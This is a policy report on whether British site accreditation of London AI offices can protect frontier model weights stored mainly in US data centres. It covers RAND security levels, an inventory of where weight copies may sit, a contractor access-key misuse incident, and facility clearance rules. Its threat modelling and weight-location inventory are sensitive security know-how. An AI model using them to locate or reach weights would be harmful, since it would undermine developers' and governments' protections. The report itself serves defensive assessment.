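# What British security accreditation of London AI offices can protect when model weights are held in the United States

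## Model weights, data centres and British site accreditation

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and all three employ researchers in London. They appear to train their leading models, and to store the resulting model weights, mainly in data centres in the United States. The British government already approves company premises to hold official secrets, and it could in principle approve the London offices too. That approval would cover the offices but not any weights stored in the United States, which are the most valuable files.

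### Weights, training and inference

An AI model of the kind these companies sell is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Training can take months and needs a cluster, which is thousands of specialised chips linked together in one or more data centres. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training in case the run fails, and again at the end. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model, and some thieves may prefer one from before the company trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

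Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but the chips that produce it still need a copy of the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists five settings in which a developer has to protect the weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on another organisation's machines.

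Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to create it, which accounts for nearly all the expense. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the cost of a frontier model in the hundreds of millions. According to RAND, the thief still needs chips for inference and the model's architecture. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture, the layout into which the weights fit, is a much smaller secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from their structure.

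A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account. These controls do not apply to a thief with a private copy, who can retrain the model and ask it anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that stolen weights could come without any of the usual mitigations.

It is hard to know how often this has happened. The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked and could not be recovered, citing press coverage of Meta and the French company Mistral. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone who already had the file does not count as theft. The lack of a public case offers little reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the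 well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### What site accreditation is

Before a government lets a company work with its secrets, it checks that a named site can hold them securely. It looks at who can enter, who works there, how staff store the material and which machines may handle it. The British form of this accreditation is facility security clearance (FSC), formerly List X, which permits one named company site to hold government assets classified SECRET or above. It does not cover the company's other buildings or a data centre abroad. It also exists to protect government assets, and a company's own model weights are not ordinarily government assets.

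### RAND's five security levels

A site is either accredited or not. People who work on the security of AI companies mostly use a scale instead, from SL1 to SL5, which RAND introduced in its 2024 report. RAND's research team interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing weights, and considered which attackers could carry out each one. Each level is defined by the attacker that a system at that level should stop. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reproduces the definitions with the resources each attacker is assumed to have.

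| Level | Attacker it should stop | Assumed resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but real access |
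| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years of work, up to $1 billion, plus state infrastructure built over decades |

RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of them, but for SL5, the highest level, it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this. The jump from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a government because targeted operations by states begin at SL4. RAND notes that the leading cyber powers can each mount SL4-type operations more than a hundred times a year.

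RAND also lists benchmark measures for each level, with each set building on the one below. It does not offer these as a complete standard or compliance checklist, and its experts agreed far less about the upper levels than the lower ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5-type operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Accreditation terms that specify "SL4" would therefore rest on a well-defined attacker but a less settled list of defences.

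There is little public evidence about how secure the companies are. The most recent is a *Financial Times* report of 4 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says two unnamed people told the newspaper that both companies are at SL3 or just below it. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, formerly of the US National Security Council, who has studied both companies' security closely, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessment without access to the company's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story.

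Anthropic has already conceded much of the point, which weakens that objection. According to Faisal, the company said in a risk report of August 2026 that two groups were "out of scope" for its current safeguards: sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain together software flaws that nobody else has yet found. The company added that no frontier developer meets that bar. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, including senior researchers, so the first exclusion alone makes Rosen's "not even fully" believable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that counted employees among the attackers in scope, but included state-sponsored programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques.

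Less evidence is available for Google DeepMind. An undated forum post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, reports that the company said it had implemented SL2 security, as its own safety framework recommended. The post describes this claim as credible, though DeepMind had offered no justification for it. The post is weak evidence of the company's security at the end of 2026.

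### The SL5 Standard

RAND described the top level but did not fully specify it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun to write a specification. In March 2026 it published version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), labelled a preliminary draft. The standard assumes the same attacker as RAND, a state-backed operation with the equivalent of about 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It is mainly concerned with a company close to automating its own AI research. At that stage the model may be worth more in use inside the company than on sale, and a rival state has strong reason to want it.

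The draft covers only what companies must start years in advance, such as building facilities and ordering hardware. It adds to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of security controls, and leaves most ordinary controls to that catalogue and to later versions. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. On its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group says that current best practice falls short of SL5, and that on the present course AI research will probably be automated before companies reach it.

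The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former chief information security officer at Google DeepMind, so people with inside knowledge of all three companies helped to shape it, although Thiergart and colleagues caution that being listed is not an endorsement. The draft has the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager accredit a secure facility, which a government would normally do. A company could therefore follow the draft fully without Britain or any other government having approved the building.

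### A researcher in King's Cross

A researcher in King's Cross, London, can work on improving a model's chemistry skills while its weights sit in an American data centre. She logs in from a company laptop, sends a job to the cluster, and reads the results a few hours later, all without copying the weights to Britain. RAND observes that most uses of weights do not require the freedom to read the whole file. A company can therefore put software between its staff and the weights that lets them work with the model but makes copying it hard.

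If the British government accredits a London AI office, inspectors can examine its doors, walls, staff and laptops. Those controls would not affect a foreign agent who bribes a technician at the American site. An agent who takes over a London employee's laptop would face some of them, but the damage would then depend on what her login permits, which is set on systems in America. An agent who gets her talking about work over dinner would not need the laptop. RAND stresses that heavy spending against one type of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, and here most of the possible gaps lie outside the inspected building.

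What the office can protect also depends on whether the asset is the weights, the knowledge of how to build them, or continued access to them.

Model weights are a single digital object, large enough (RAND assumed terabytes) that moving them takes time and may attract notice. A company can confine them to a few closely watched systems. Anyone who steals them has a working model at once. The weights are not held in the King's Cross office, so the office matters only as a way of reaching them.

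Unlike model weights, knowledge of how to build a model can sit in people's heads as well as in code and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Some of the most valuable insights are small. Participants in the workshop behind their report thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or party conversation. Such leaks matter because better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

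Someone who steals an insight, unlike someone who steals weights, has no model to run and needs chips, data and skilled engineers to make use of it. But the insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A thief who had stolen the technique before publication could have made every later model more useful. They therefore grade insights on a separate five-level scale, and suggest that a company might reasonably hold its weights to level 4 and its insights to level 2. The distinction matters for a London office because researchers bring their knowledge to King's Cross even when the weights stay in the United States.

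Continued access is the ability to keep using a model whose weights someone else holds. Thiergart and colleagues include availability among their security aims, alongside confidentiality and integrity (freedom from tampering), and an office that works by remote login depends on it completely. An incident at Anthropic shows that people can use a model without possessing its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in 2026 a few contractors obtained an access key they should not have had and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

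If the contractors had copied the file, there would have been no connection to cut off. But legitimate users can be cut off in the same way. The researcher in King's Cross can use the model only as long as the company and the authorities where the data centre is located allow her to connect, and a British certificate for her office does not oblige either of them to do so.

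## Establishing where the staff, the computing power and the weights are

Before accrediting a London AI office, an assessor needs to know who works there, which data centres they log in to, and where copies of the weights are. The companies do not publish this information, but an assessor can work out much of it from office leases, satellite images and cloud companies' lists of the models they run in each country. The assessor will then know what to ask the companies directly.

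### The London offices

Anthropic had more than 200 people in London in April 2026, including 60 AI researchers, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *All aboard Claude* (2026). Its new office at Regent's Place covers 158,000 square feet and has room for about 800 people. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* places it in the Knowledge Quarter, the district around King's Cross where OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also have offices.

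The building has room for 800 desks, many of which will go to people who never work on a model. Anthropic says it is expanding to meet demand from European businesses, which suggests that many of the staff will work in sales and support. If researchers kept their present share of the staff, a full building would hold at most about 240 of them. An assessor should ask Anthropic for the actual number, because researchers and engineers are the most likely to have logins that give access to the weights.

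OpenAI also has about 200 people in London, working on research, engineering, customer support, policy and sales. Its new office, at Regent Quarter in King's Cross, will have room for 544 people, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Osborne Clarke (2026), the law firm that advised OpenAI on the lease, puts the office at 88,500 square feet. According to ITPro's *OpenAI announces first permanent London office in UK expansion push*, the London teams contribute to future model development and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

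The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London* describes OpenAI's permanent office at Regent Quarter as already open, but OpenAI gives the date as 2027. The date matters for Facility Security Clearance (FSC) because OpenAI's London researchers work at another address until the move, and approval of that address would not transfer to Regent Quarter.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, according to ITPro's *Google Cloud announces UK data residency for agentic AI services*, so its London site is not a branch of an American laboratory. Costello (2026), Google's vice-president for the UK, writes in *From AI potential to agentic reality* that the company opened an office called Platform 37 in King's Cross earlier in the year. This is probably the "landscraper" that Shehadi, in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London*, expected to open in the summer. Neither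 Costello nor Shehadi gives a headcount for DeepMind.

An assessor would also have to find out which floors DeepMind uses. Costello describes plans for Platform 37 to include a public space called The AI Exchange, a customer showroom and a three-storey atrium. Google evidently wants visitors in parts of the building, so the site to accredit may be only a few floors.

### The training sites

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes estimates for the world's largest AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains that staff find sites through company announcements, news reports and social media, then estimate their size from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. The main measure is IT power, the electricity that the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers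 ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Epoch AI and press reports link the three companies to the following sites, all of which are in the United States. Where no power figure is available, the table gives computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Company using it | Site | Owner or operator | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW in November 2026; 1,925 MW planned for 2028 |
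| Anthropic | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 200,000 H100 equivalents in February 2025 |
| Anthropic | Monarch campus, West Virginia | Nscale | First lease signed in August 2026; a further 460 MW under negotiation in October |
| OpenAI | Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW in November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Stargate New Mexico | Not stated | 1,750 MW planned for 2028 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW in November 2026 |
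| OpenAI and Microsoft | Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW planned for 2028 |
| Google DeepMind | Papillion, Nebraska | Google | 80,000 H100 equivalents in August 2024 |

The sizes are rough estimates. Epoch AI reports that about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle could easily be between 740 and 1,450 MW. Analysts also disagree. In *Data Centers 2026*, datacenterrichness notes that Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first site to reach 1,000 MW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. This hardly matters for accreditation, because the assessor needs to know the country, the owner and the tenant, and the evidence for those is firmer than the evidence for power capacity.

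What each site does is less certain. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* describes New Carlisle as major infrastructure for training Anthropic's Claude models, and Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites as a linked pair used in training for OpenAI and for Microsoft's own cloud. This is trade journalism, not a company statement, and it does not link any particular model to any particular site. A data centre may also run many jobs at once for different users, according to Epoch AI, so a site that trains one model may be answering customers' requests with another.

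Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on other companies' buildings. Koopman (2026), in *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback*, reports that Anthropic agreed in August to lease capacity at Nscale's Monarch campus for six years, for $44.6 billion. Nscale is British, but the campus is in West Virginia, so the deal gives Anthropic another place in the United States where it could hold its weights.

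Google owns data centres and uses its own chips, called TPUs. An assessor of DeepMind can therefore ask one parent company about the office, the cluster and the building that houses it. An assessor of Anthropic also has to deal with Amazon, SpaceXAI and Nscale, because their staff may have access to the machines.

But Google is harder to follow from outside. Companies that rent computing power must sign contracts, which reporters hear about, while Google can move a model between its own sites without an agreement with anyone. The figure for Papillion is more than two years old, and DeepMind has almost certainly used other sites since.

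### One model's weights from training to sale

Copies of a model's weights multiply, as with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sells through Amazon's cloud and other routes. The weights are first saved as checkpoints, which are so large and saved so often that it makes sense to store them near the training chips. If Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 at New Carlisle, the checkpoints were probably stored in Indiana too. But Neowin links New Carlisle only to Claude models in general, so even this first location is a guess.

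Anthropic presumably keeps at least one backup of the weights at a separate site, because a fire could destroy every copy in the same building. It does not publish the location. A backup could be almost anywhere, since it needs no AI chips and a few terabytes fit on a handful of drives. One could be in Britain, in an ordinary data centre too small for Epoch AI to notice, but there is no evidence either way.

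Researchers then need working copies of the weights where their experiments run, which need not be where the researchers are. Experiments can also create new weights. Retraining the model to make it better at chemistry, for example, produces another set nearly as valuable as the original, and a large research team may produce hundreds. Copies on researchers' own machines are a separate risk.

A research copy would be in Britain if the company had suitable chips there and used them for research. There is no public sign that Anthropic or OpenAI does this. Google is the most likely of the three to do so, because it owns a data centre at Waltham Cross, near London, which Costello says opened in September 2025. She describes it as part of a £5 billion investment in Britain's AI economy but does not say whether DeepMind's researchers use it.

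The last copies are for customers, and at this stage the weights of Opus 4.6 did reach Britain. Customers can also create their own copies by adapting a model. On Google Cloud, they can choose where to store the resulting custom weights, which stay there. A British bank or ministry may therefore have a set of weights in London, though how much of the original model it contains depends on how the model was adapted.

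### Models that cloud companies already run in Britain

A cloud company that promises to process requests entirely in Britain must have the model's weights there, because inference needs a local copy. The promise has to be about processing, however, and cloud companies' terms are easy to misread. *Regional availability*, a page from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists three options for where requests are processed: in one region, anywhere within a wider geography such as the European Union, or anywhere in the world. Only the single-region option shows that a copy is in London. With the other two, a customer in London can use a model whose weights are somewhere else.

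HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a repost of an article by an Amazon engineer, describes an organisation headquartered in the United States that wanted its engineers to use Claude for programming but insisted that the processing happen in London. In August 2026 AWS could do this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but not with the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On one of Amazon's two routes to Claude, the European option could send a request from London to Frankfurt, Ireland or Paris.

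AWS was offering Claude in London well before that. Its *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now available on Amazon Bedrock in London* (2025) announced the model in June 2025, and AWS's regional table lists it for processing within London. The table's March 2026 version lists Sonnet 4.6 for London-only processing but not Opus 4.6. AWS may have added Opus between March and August, or one of the two sources may be wrong.

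An assessor can settle such a conflict with an ordinary customer account. AWS logs each request and the region that handled it, so the assessor can send a request to Opus 4.6 through the London-only route and look for the entry in the London logs. The Amazon engineer recommends repeating the search in every other region, where it should find nothing. The test would confirm that there is a copy of the weights in London, but it would not show how many copies there are or who at Amazon can reach them.

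OpenAI's models reached Britain through Microsoft. Microsoft's *Generally available* (2023) announced GPT-3.5 Turbo in its UK South region in June 2023, so an OpenAI model has probably been in Britain for more than three years. By mid-2026, Microsoft listed versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini for processing inside UK South. Newer models, up to GPT-5.4, appear under UK South in its pay-per-request tables only with "global" processing, which lets Microsoft answer from any region where it has deployed the model. The listing therefore doesn't prove that the newer models are deployed in Britain, though they may well be.

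The phrase "UK data residency" could mislead an assessor. OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025) records that the company extended its storage option to Britain in October 2025. Under that option, OpenAI stores customers' material in Britain, such as conversations and uploaded files. *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* treats the location of the model's processing as a separate commitment, which in October 2026 OpenAI made for the United States, the United Arab Emirates, and a European area that excludes Britain. OpenAI's own service therefore provides no evidence that weights are held in Britain.

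Google has offered processing in Britain for successive versions of Flash, its faster and cheaper line of Gemini models. It promised this for Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Data residency for machine learning processing to be made available*, and Google Cloud did so for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. Costello wrote that Gemini 3.5 Flash would follow by late June 2026, for sensitive government and business uses. Google would have to confirm whether the larger Gemini 4 is also in Britain, where it might run in Google's own data centre or in rented space. Google Cloud also sells Anthropic's models, but does not list Britain as a processing location for them.

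Most of the copies that an outsider can confirm in Britain are of older or smaller models. Google Cloud's list already includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, both well past Opus 4.6, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A thief would still gain something from the British copies, because Opus 4.6 is a capable model and its structure may reveal a good deal about its successors. These copies are also within reach of British law, unlike the ones in Indiana or Texas, but they are in data centres run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, not in the London offices.

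### Whether the weights are "mainly" in the United States

The case for thinking that the weights are held in the United States rests on where the computing power is. Epoch AI finds more large AI data centres there than in any other country. Texas alone has 15 of the 99 sites it lists, and every large site it connects with the three companies is American. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold outside the United States, so this pattern is unlikely to result from overlooking sites abroad. Frontier training needs very large sites, so the companies probably train their leading models mostly in the United States, and most of the checkpoints are probably there too.

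Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated in 2026 that the 86 sites it then listed held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, so more than half was at sites it did not list. The dataset also measures chips and electricity, so it can show where a company is able to train a model but not where the model's weights are stored.

The premise that the weights are held in the United States is much weaker for models already on sale. AWS offers processing of Claude Opus 4.8 within Ireland, Stockholm, Tokyo and Melbourne, so there should be copies in all four. OpenAI processes customers' requests to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna in the United Arab Emirates. Most of the copies, and most of the chips running them, may be in the United States, but a thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected. The number of countries with a copy is therefore a better guide to the risk than America's share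 of the total.

"Mainly in the United States" therefore describes training better than sales. Models that a company has finished but not released fall somewhere in between. They are likely to be the most valuable weights, and they do not appear on customer price lists. They are probably near the American clusters, but this is inferred from the location of the companies' training and research chips.

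An assessor should ask each company for a dated list of every country where the company or any of its suppliers holds a complete set of weights, with separate entries for checkpoints, backups, research versions and copies that serve customers. For each copy, the list should include the owner of the building and whether anyone in London can access the weights. The list will need regular updates because data centre capacity changes quickly. Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in the world in early November 2026, but SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had overtaken it before the end of the month.

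### The inventory

In the table below, "high" confidence means the company or its supplier has stated the fact, or press reports agree on it. "Medium" means the entry is based on outside estimates, trade journalism or a company's stated plan. "Low" means the entry is inferred from how such companies usually work.

| Asset | Location | Operator | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's London staff: more than 200, with 60 researchers | London; new office for 800 at Regent's Place | Anthropic | High for the office, medium for the number of researchers |
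| OpenAI's London staff: about 200 | London; office for 544 at Regent Quarter from 2027 | OpenAI | High |
| Google DeepMind's London staff: number not established | London, probably including Platform 37 | Google | High for the city, low for the floors |
| Anthropic's training clusters | New Carlisle, Indiana; possibly Colossus 1 and West Virginia | Amazon, SpaceXAI, Nscale | Medium |
| OpenAI's training clusters | Abilene, Texas; Atlanta, Georgia; Wisconsin | Oracle, Microsoft | Medium |
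| Google DeepMind's training clusters | Papillion, Nebraska, and other Google sites | Google | Medium for the country, low for the current sites |
| Training checkpoints | Probably near the American clusters | The laboratory and the owner of the site | Low |
| Backups | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Research copies and unreleased models | Probably the United States; possibly Britain for Google | The laboratory and the owner of the site | Low |
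| Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, copies serving customers | London, among other places | Amazon | High, as of August 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, copies serving customers | Microsoft's UK South region, among other places | Microsoft | High, as of mid-2026 |
| Gemini Flash models, copies serving customers | Britain, among other places | Google | High for 2.5 Flash in 2025, medium for 3.5 Flash |
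| Newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models, copies serving customers | The United States and several other countries; Britain not established | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others | Medium abroad, low for Britain |
| Customers' adapted versions | Wherever the customer chose, possibly London | The cloud company | Low for any particular copy |

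## Checking whether a London office can be accredited

A London AI office can get facility security clearance (FSC) only if it needs to hold the government's own secrets, which developing commercial models does not require.

The rules for defence suppliers are in the Ministry of Defence's *Facility Security Clearance (FSC) Policy and Guidance for UK Defence Suppliers* (2024). Version 1.4, from March 2024, appears to be current, as the ministry's online index, *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), updated on 2 December 2026, lists no replacement. Other departments accredit their own suppliers using the same Cabinet Office security standard (GovS 007) as a baseline, so some details could differ if another department sponsored the office.

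### An example company

Suppose an American AI company owns all the shares in a British subsidiary, Example AI. The subsidiary rents three floors in King's Cross and employs 200 people, including 60 researchers who log in to a cluster in Indiana. It has no government contracts. Two of its four directors are Americans in California, and the other two are British nationals, one in San Francisco and one in London. For a real company, an assessor can look up the directors' nationalities and countries of residence at Companies House, the public register of British companies.

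| Test | Result for Example AI | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Fails | A contracting authority with classified work for it |
| Classified assets on the premises | Fails | A contract at SECRET or above, with the work or material in the office |
| Companies House registration | Passes | Nothing more |
| Board nationality | Fails, with one qualifying director in four | A second British director living in Britain, and a British chair |
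| Security officers | Fails until it appoints them | At least two British nationals with security vetting |
| Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) | Needs a special arrangement | Limits on the parent's power over classified work |
| Site review | Could pass for part of the office | Physical and computer security, at its own expense |
| Repeat visits | Not yet relevant | A visit every two years for SECRET, or every year for TOP SECRET |

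### Sponsorship and classified assets

Example AI cannot apply for clearance itself, because a contracting authority has to sponsor it. The sponsor can be a British department or agency, a company that already holds FSC and wants to subcontract classified work, an international organisation such as NATO, or a foreign government that has a security agreement with Britain. The American government could therefore, in principle, sponsor a London office that it wanted to hold American secrets.

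Sponsorship also has two key requirements, according to *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, the Ministry of Defence web page of the team that runs the process (ISAC). There must be a contract at SECRET or above, or at CONFIDENTIAL or above for foreign material, and the company must need to do the work or hold the material on its own premises. If Example AI's staff could read the secret papers in a government building instead, the King's Cross office would not need clearance.

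The main obstacle is that the company's most valuable asset, the model weights, is not classified at any of Britain's three levels (OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET). Under the FSC policy, the classified assets at a supplier's site are those that a department has provided or that the supplier has produced under a government contract, and the department owns both. The weights meet neither condition, because the American parent made them with its own money for its own use and owns them. They are also in Indiana, so they would fail the "on the premises" part of the test as well.

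The UK government can classify some privately developed technology. Its *Private Venture (PV) Security Grading and PV Exhibition Clearance Applications* describes a process for grading defence-related equipment that British industry has funded and developed itself. A military planning tool that Google DeepMind developed in London might fit that description, but a general-purpose model built in America does not fit it well.

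But if such a tool is graded, a British subsidiary might need the ministry's permission to share it with its American parent. According to the UK government's *Form 680 policy and guidance*, a British company needs approval before it agrees to release defence-related material graded OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE or above to a foreign entity, and an American parent is a foreign entity. (OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE is a marking for the more sensitive material within OFFICIAL.)

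Classifying the weights of a model already on sale would be even less practical, because British rules would require every data centre abroad with a copy to get clearance to hold SECRET files. Classifying an unreleased model's weights is less far-fetched, since there are fewer copies and fewer people use them.

### The board and the security officers

At least half of the directors must be British nationals who legally reside in Britain. Dual nationals count if one of their nationalities is British, subject to any restrictions. The British director in San Francisco does not count, which leaves Example AI with one qualifying director out of four. If she moved back to London, the company would have exactly half, but the chair would then have to be British and have a casting vote. The ministry may ask for a British majority, or three out of four, if the contract concerns critical national infrastructure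 or puts particularly large quantities of classified material on the premises.

The policy allows a company to meet this test with either its board of directors or a "UK Management Board". An American parent might prefer the management board, because it could leave the company's directors in place and appoint British managers to the new board. An assessor should ask what the management board can decide and whether the parent can overrule it.

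Example AI also has to appoint people to run its security:

- a board member who is responsible for security across the company
- a facility security controller, who manages it day to day
- a personnel security controller, who decides which employees to put forward for national security vetting
- a cyber security officer, who oversees the security of information on the company's computers.

The first three must be British or dual British nationals and pass vetting. One employee can be both the facility controller and the personnel controller, so the minimum is two people. A company with hundreds of staff in London should be able to find them.

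### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Example AI is almost certainly under FOCI. The Ministry of Defence applies the term whenever a foreign interest has the power to direct a company's management or operations in a way that may be contrary to British national security. The power can be direct or indirect, and it counts even if it has never been used. A parent that owns every share has that power, even if its government is friendly to Britain.

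This does not rule out clearance. Officials consider five factors:

- any evidence of economic or government espionage against Britain
- any record of unauthorised technology transfer
- the type and sensitivity of the assets that the site will hold
- the nature and extent of the foreign influence
- the share of the company that a foreign government or other party owns or controls.

They look at the foreign owner's government as well as the owner itself. An American parent with a clean record would do well on the first two factors and badly on the last.

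The standard remedy is a half-British board, but its protection is limited because a sole shareholder can ordinarily replace the directors. The policy partly addresses this. The company must report any change to its board immediately, and in advance where possible, and ISAC must repeat its checks if the ownership or executive board changes. The ministry should therefore learn of a replacement, though possibly too late to prevent it.

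An AI company's parent may also have power that bypasses the board. If engineers in California administer the laptops and logins used in King's Cross, they could perhaps read what is on them without consulting the directors. Example AI would probably need a separate computer system for classified work, run by its own cleared staff. This is the most important special arrangement, and checking the directors' nationalities would not reveal the need for it.

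Foreign investment in the parent company may also go unreported. A cleared company must report any acquisition that would bring a foreign interest's holding to 5% or more of its stock. But the parent owns all of Example AI's stock, so a foreign state's investment fund could buy 10% of the parent without any of that stock changing hands. It is unclear whether the rule would require anyone to report the purchase, so a sponsor should make reporting such purchases a duty under the contract.

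The UK government's *Industrial Security* (2018), the guidance for what was then called List X, allowed a foreign-owned company to bring over only a "manageable number" of foreign nationals from its parent, and the department had to approve the number. That limit would be awkward for an AI company that moves researchers between San Francisco and London, but the 2024 policy does not repeat it. A company must still report appointing anyone who is not British, or who has dual nationality, to a post with influence over who works on classified projects.

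### The site review and repeat visits

If Example AI found a sponsor and made the required changes to its board, it would fill in a form, and ISAC would ask other organisations about the company's competence and reliability. In the 2018 guidance, these included the Security Service (MI5), the export control authorities and HM Revenue and Customs. The guidance also warned that foreign ownership might mean consulting security authorities abroad, which could delay approval.

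An ISAC adviser then reviews the site's physical security, management and procedures, and advises the company on improvements. The government charges no fee, but the company pays for the work. The company must also pass Industry Personnel Security Assurance, an assessment of how it handles staff vetting. Once everything is in place, ISAC confirms the clearance in writing and informs the local police. If ISAC refuses clearance, it may be unable to explain why, for reasons of national security.

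The sponsor cannot award the contract until the clearance comes through. If the company needs secret material to prepare a bid, ISAC can grant a provisional clearance. After the contract is signed but before classified work begins, the adviser returns to brief the security staff and assess the risks of the particular job. The adviser may then ask for more barriers or alarms.

Example AI would probably not seek accreditation for all three floors. The policy allows for premises where only part of the space is used for classified work, so the company could fit out a single floor, or even one room, which would be cheaper and fully satisfy the sponsor. But the 60 researchers would still log in to the Indiana cluster from the other floors, where the classified contract would change very little.

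ISAC repeats its visits every two years if the site holds material up to SECRET, and every year if it holds TOP SECRET. An AI company may replace its models and computer systems within two years. The company also has to report changes that might affect security as they happen, including changes to its IT and accommodation, and for an AI office this duty is probably more useful than the visits. But the duty covers only the security of the classified work, so the company would not have to report a new connection to the cluster unless it affected the classified material.

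The company also needs continuing classified work to justify its clearance. When a contract ends and the company no longer needs to hold classified material, the sponsor makes sure the material is removed or destroyed and tells ISAC that the company has stopped doing classified work.

### Why outsiders cannot check

Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind may already have a cleared site in London. The public would not know, because the ministry treats the fact that a company holds FSC as OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE to avoid drawing attention to what is on the site. A company may tell government personnel and other cleared suppliers about its clearance but may not mention it in advertising or publicity, so a search of the companies' websites would not show whether any of them is cleared.

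Government officials can get the answer from ISAC, but customers, journalists and members of the public cannot. FSC is therefore unsuitable for reassuring the public that a London AI office is secure.

### Classified work in American data centres

FSC covers only the named site, so Example AI would need the agreement of both governments to send classified work to a data centre in Indiana. The Ministry of Defence notice *Subcontracting or Collaborating on Classified UK MOD Programmes* (April 2026) sets out the procedure.

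Suppose Example AI wins a SECRET contract to adapt its model for military analysts and wants to train it on its parent's cluster. The contract is with Example AI, so the parent counts as a third party even though it owns Example AI. This is true even without a subcontract between them, because the notice also covers "collaboration", which includes any release of classified material to another company in support of the programme.

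Example AI would first have to consult the ministry's project team and then apply for approval on form F1686. The ministry will approve the release of SECRET material only if the overseas site already has its own clearance. If the parent wanted to pass some of the work to the cloud company that owns the building, it would have to submit a further application through Example AI. None of these approvals replaces an export licence.

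The notice describes the Official Secrets Act and the National Security Act as inappropriate for an overseas contract, so ISAC supplies other security conditions for the contract. ISAC then arranges for the host country's security authority to oversee the work. In Indiana, American officials would oversee it, and Britain would depend on what they told it.

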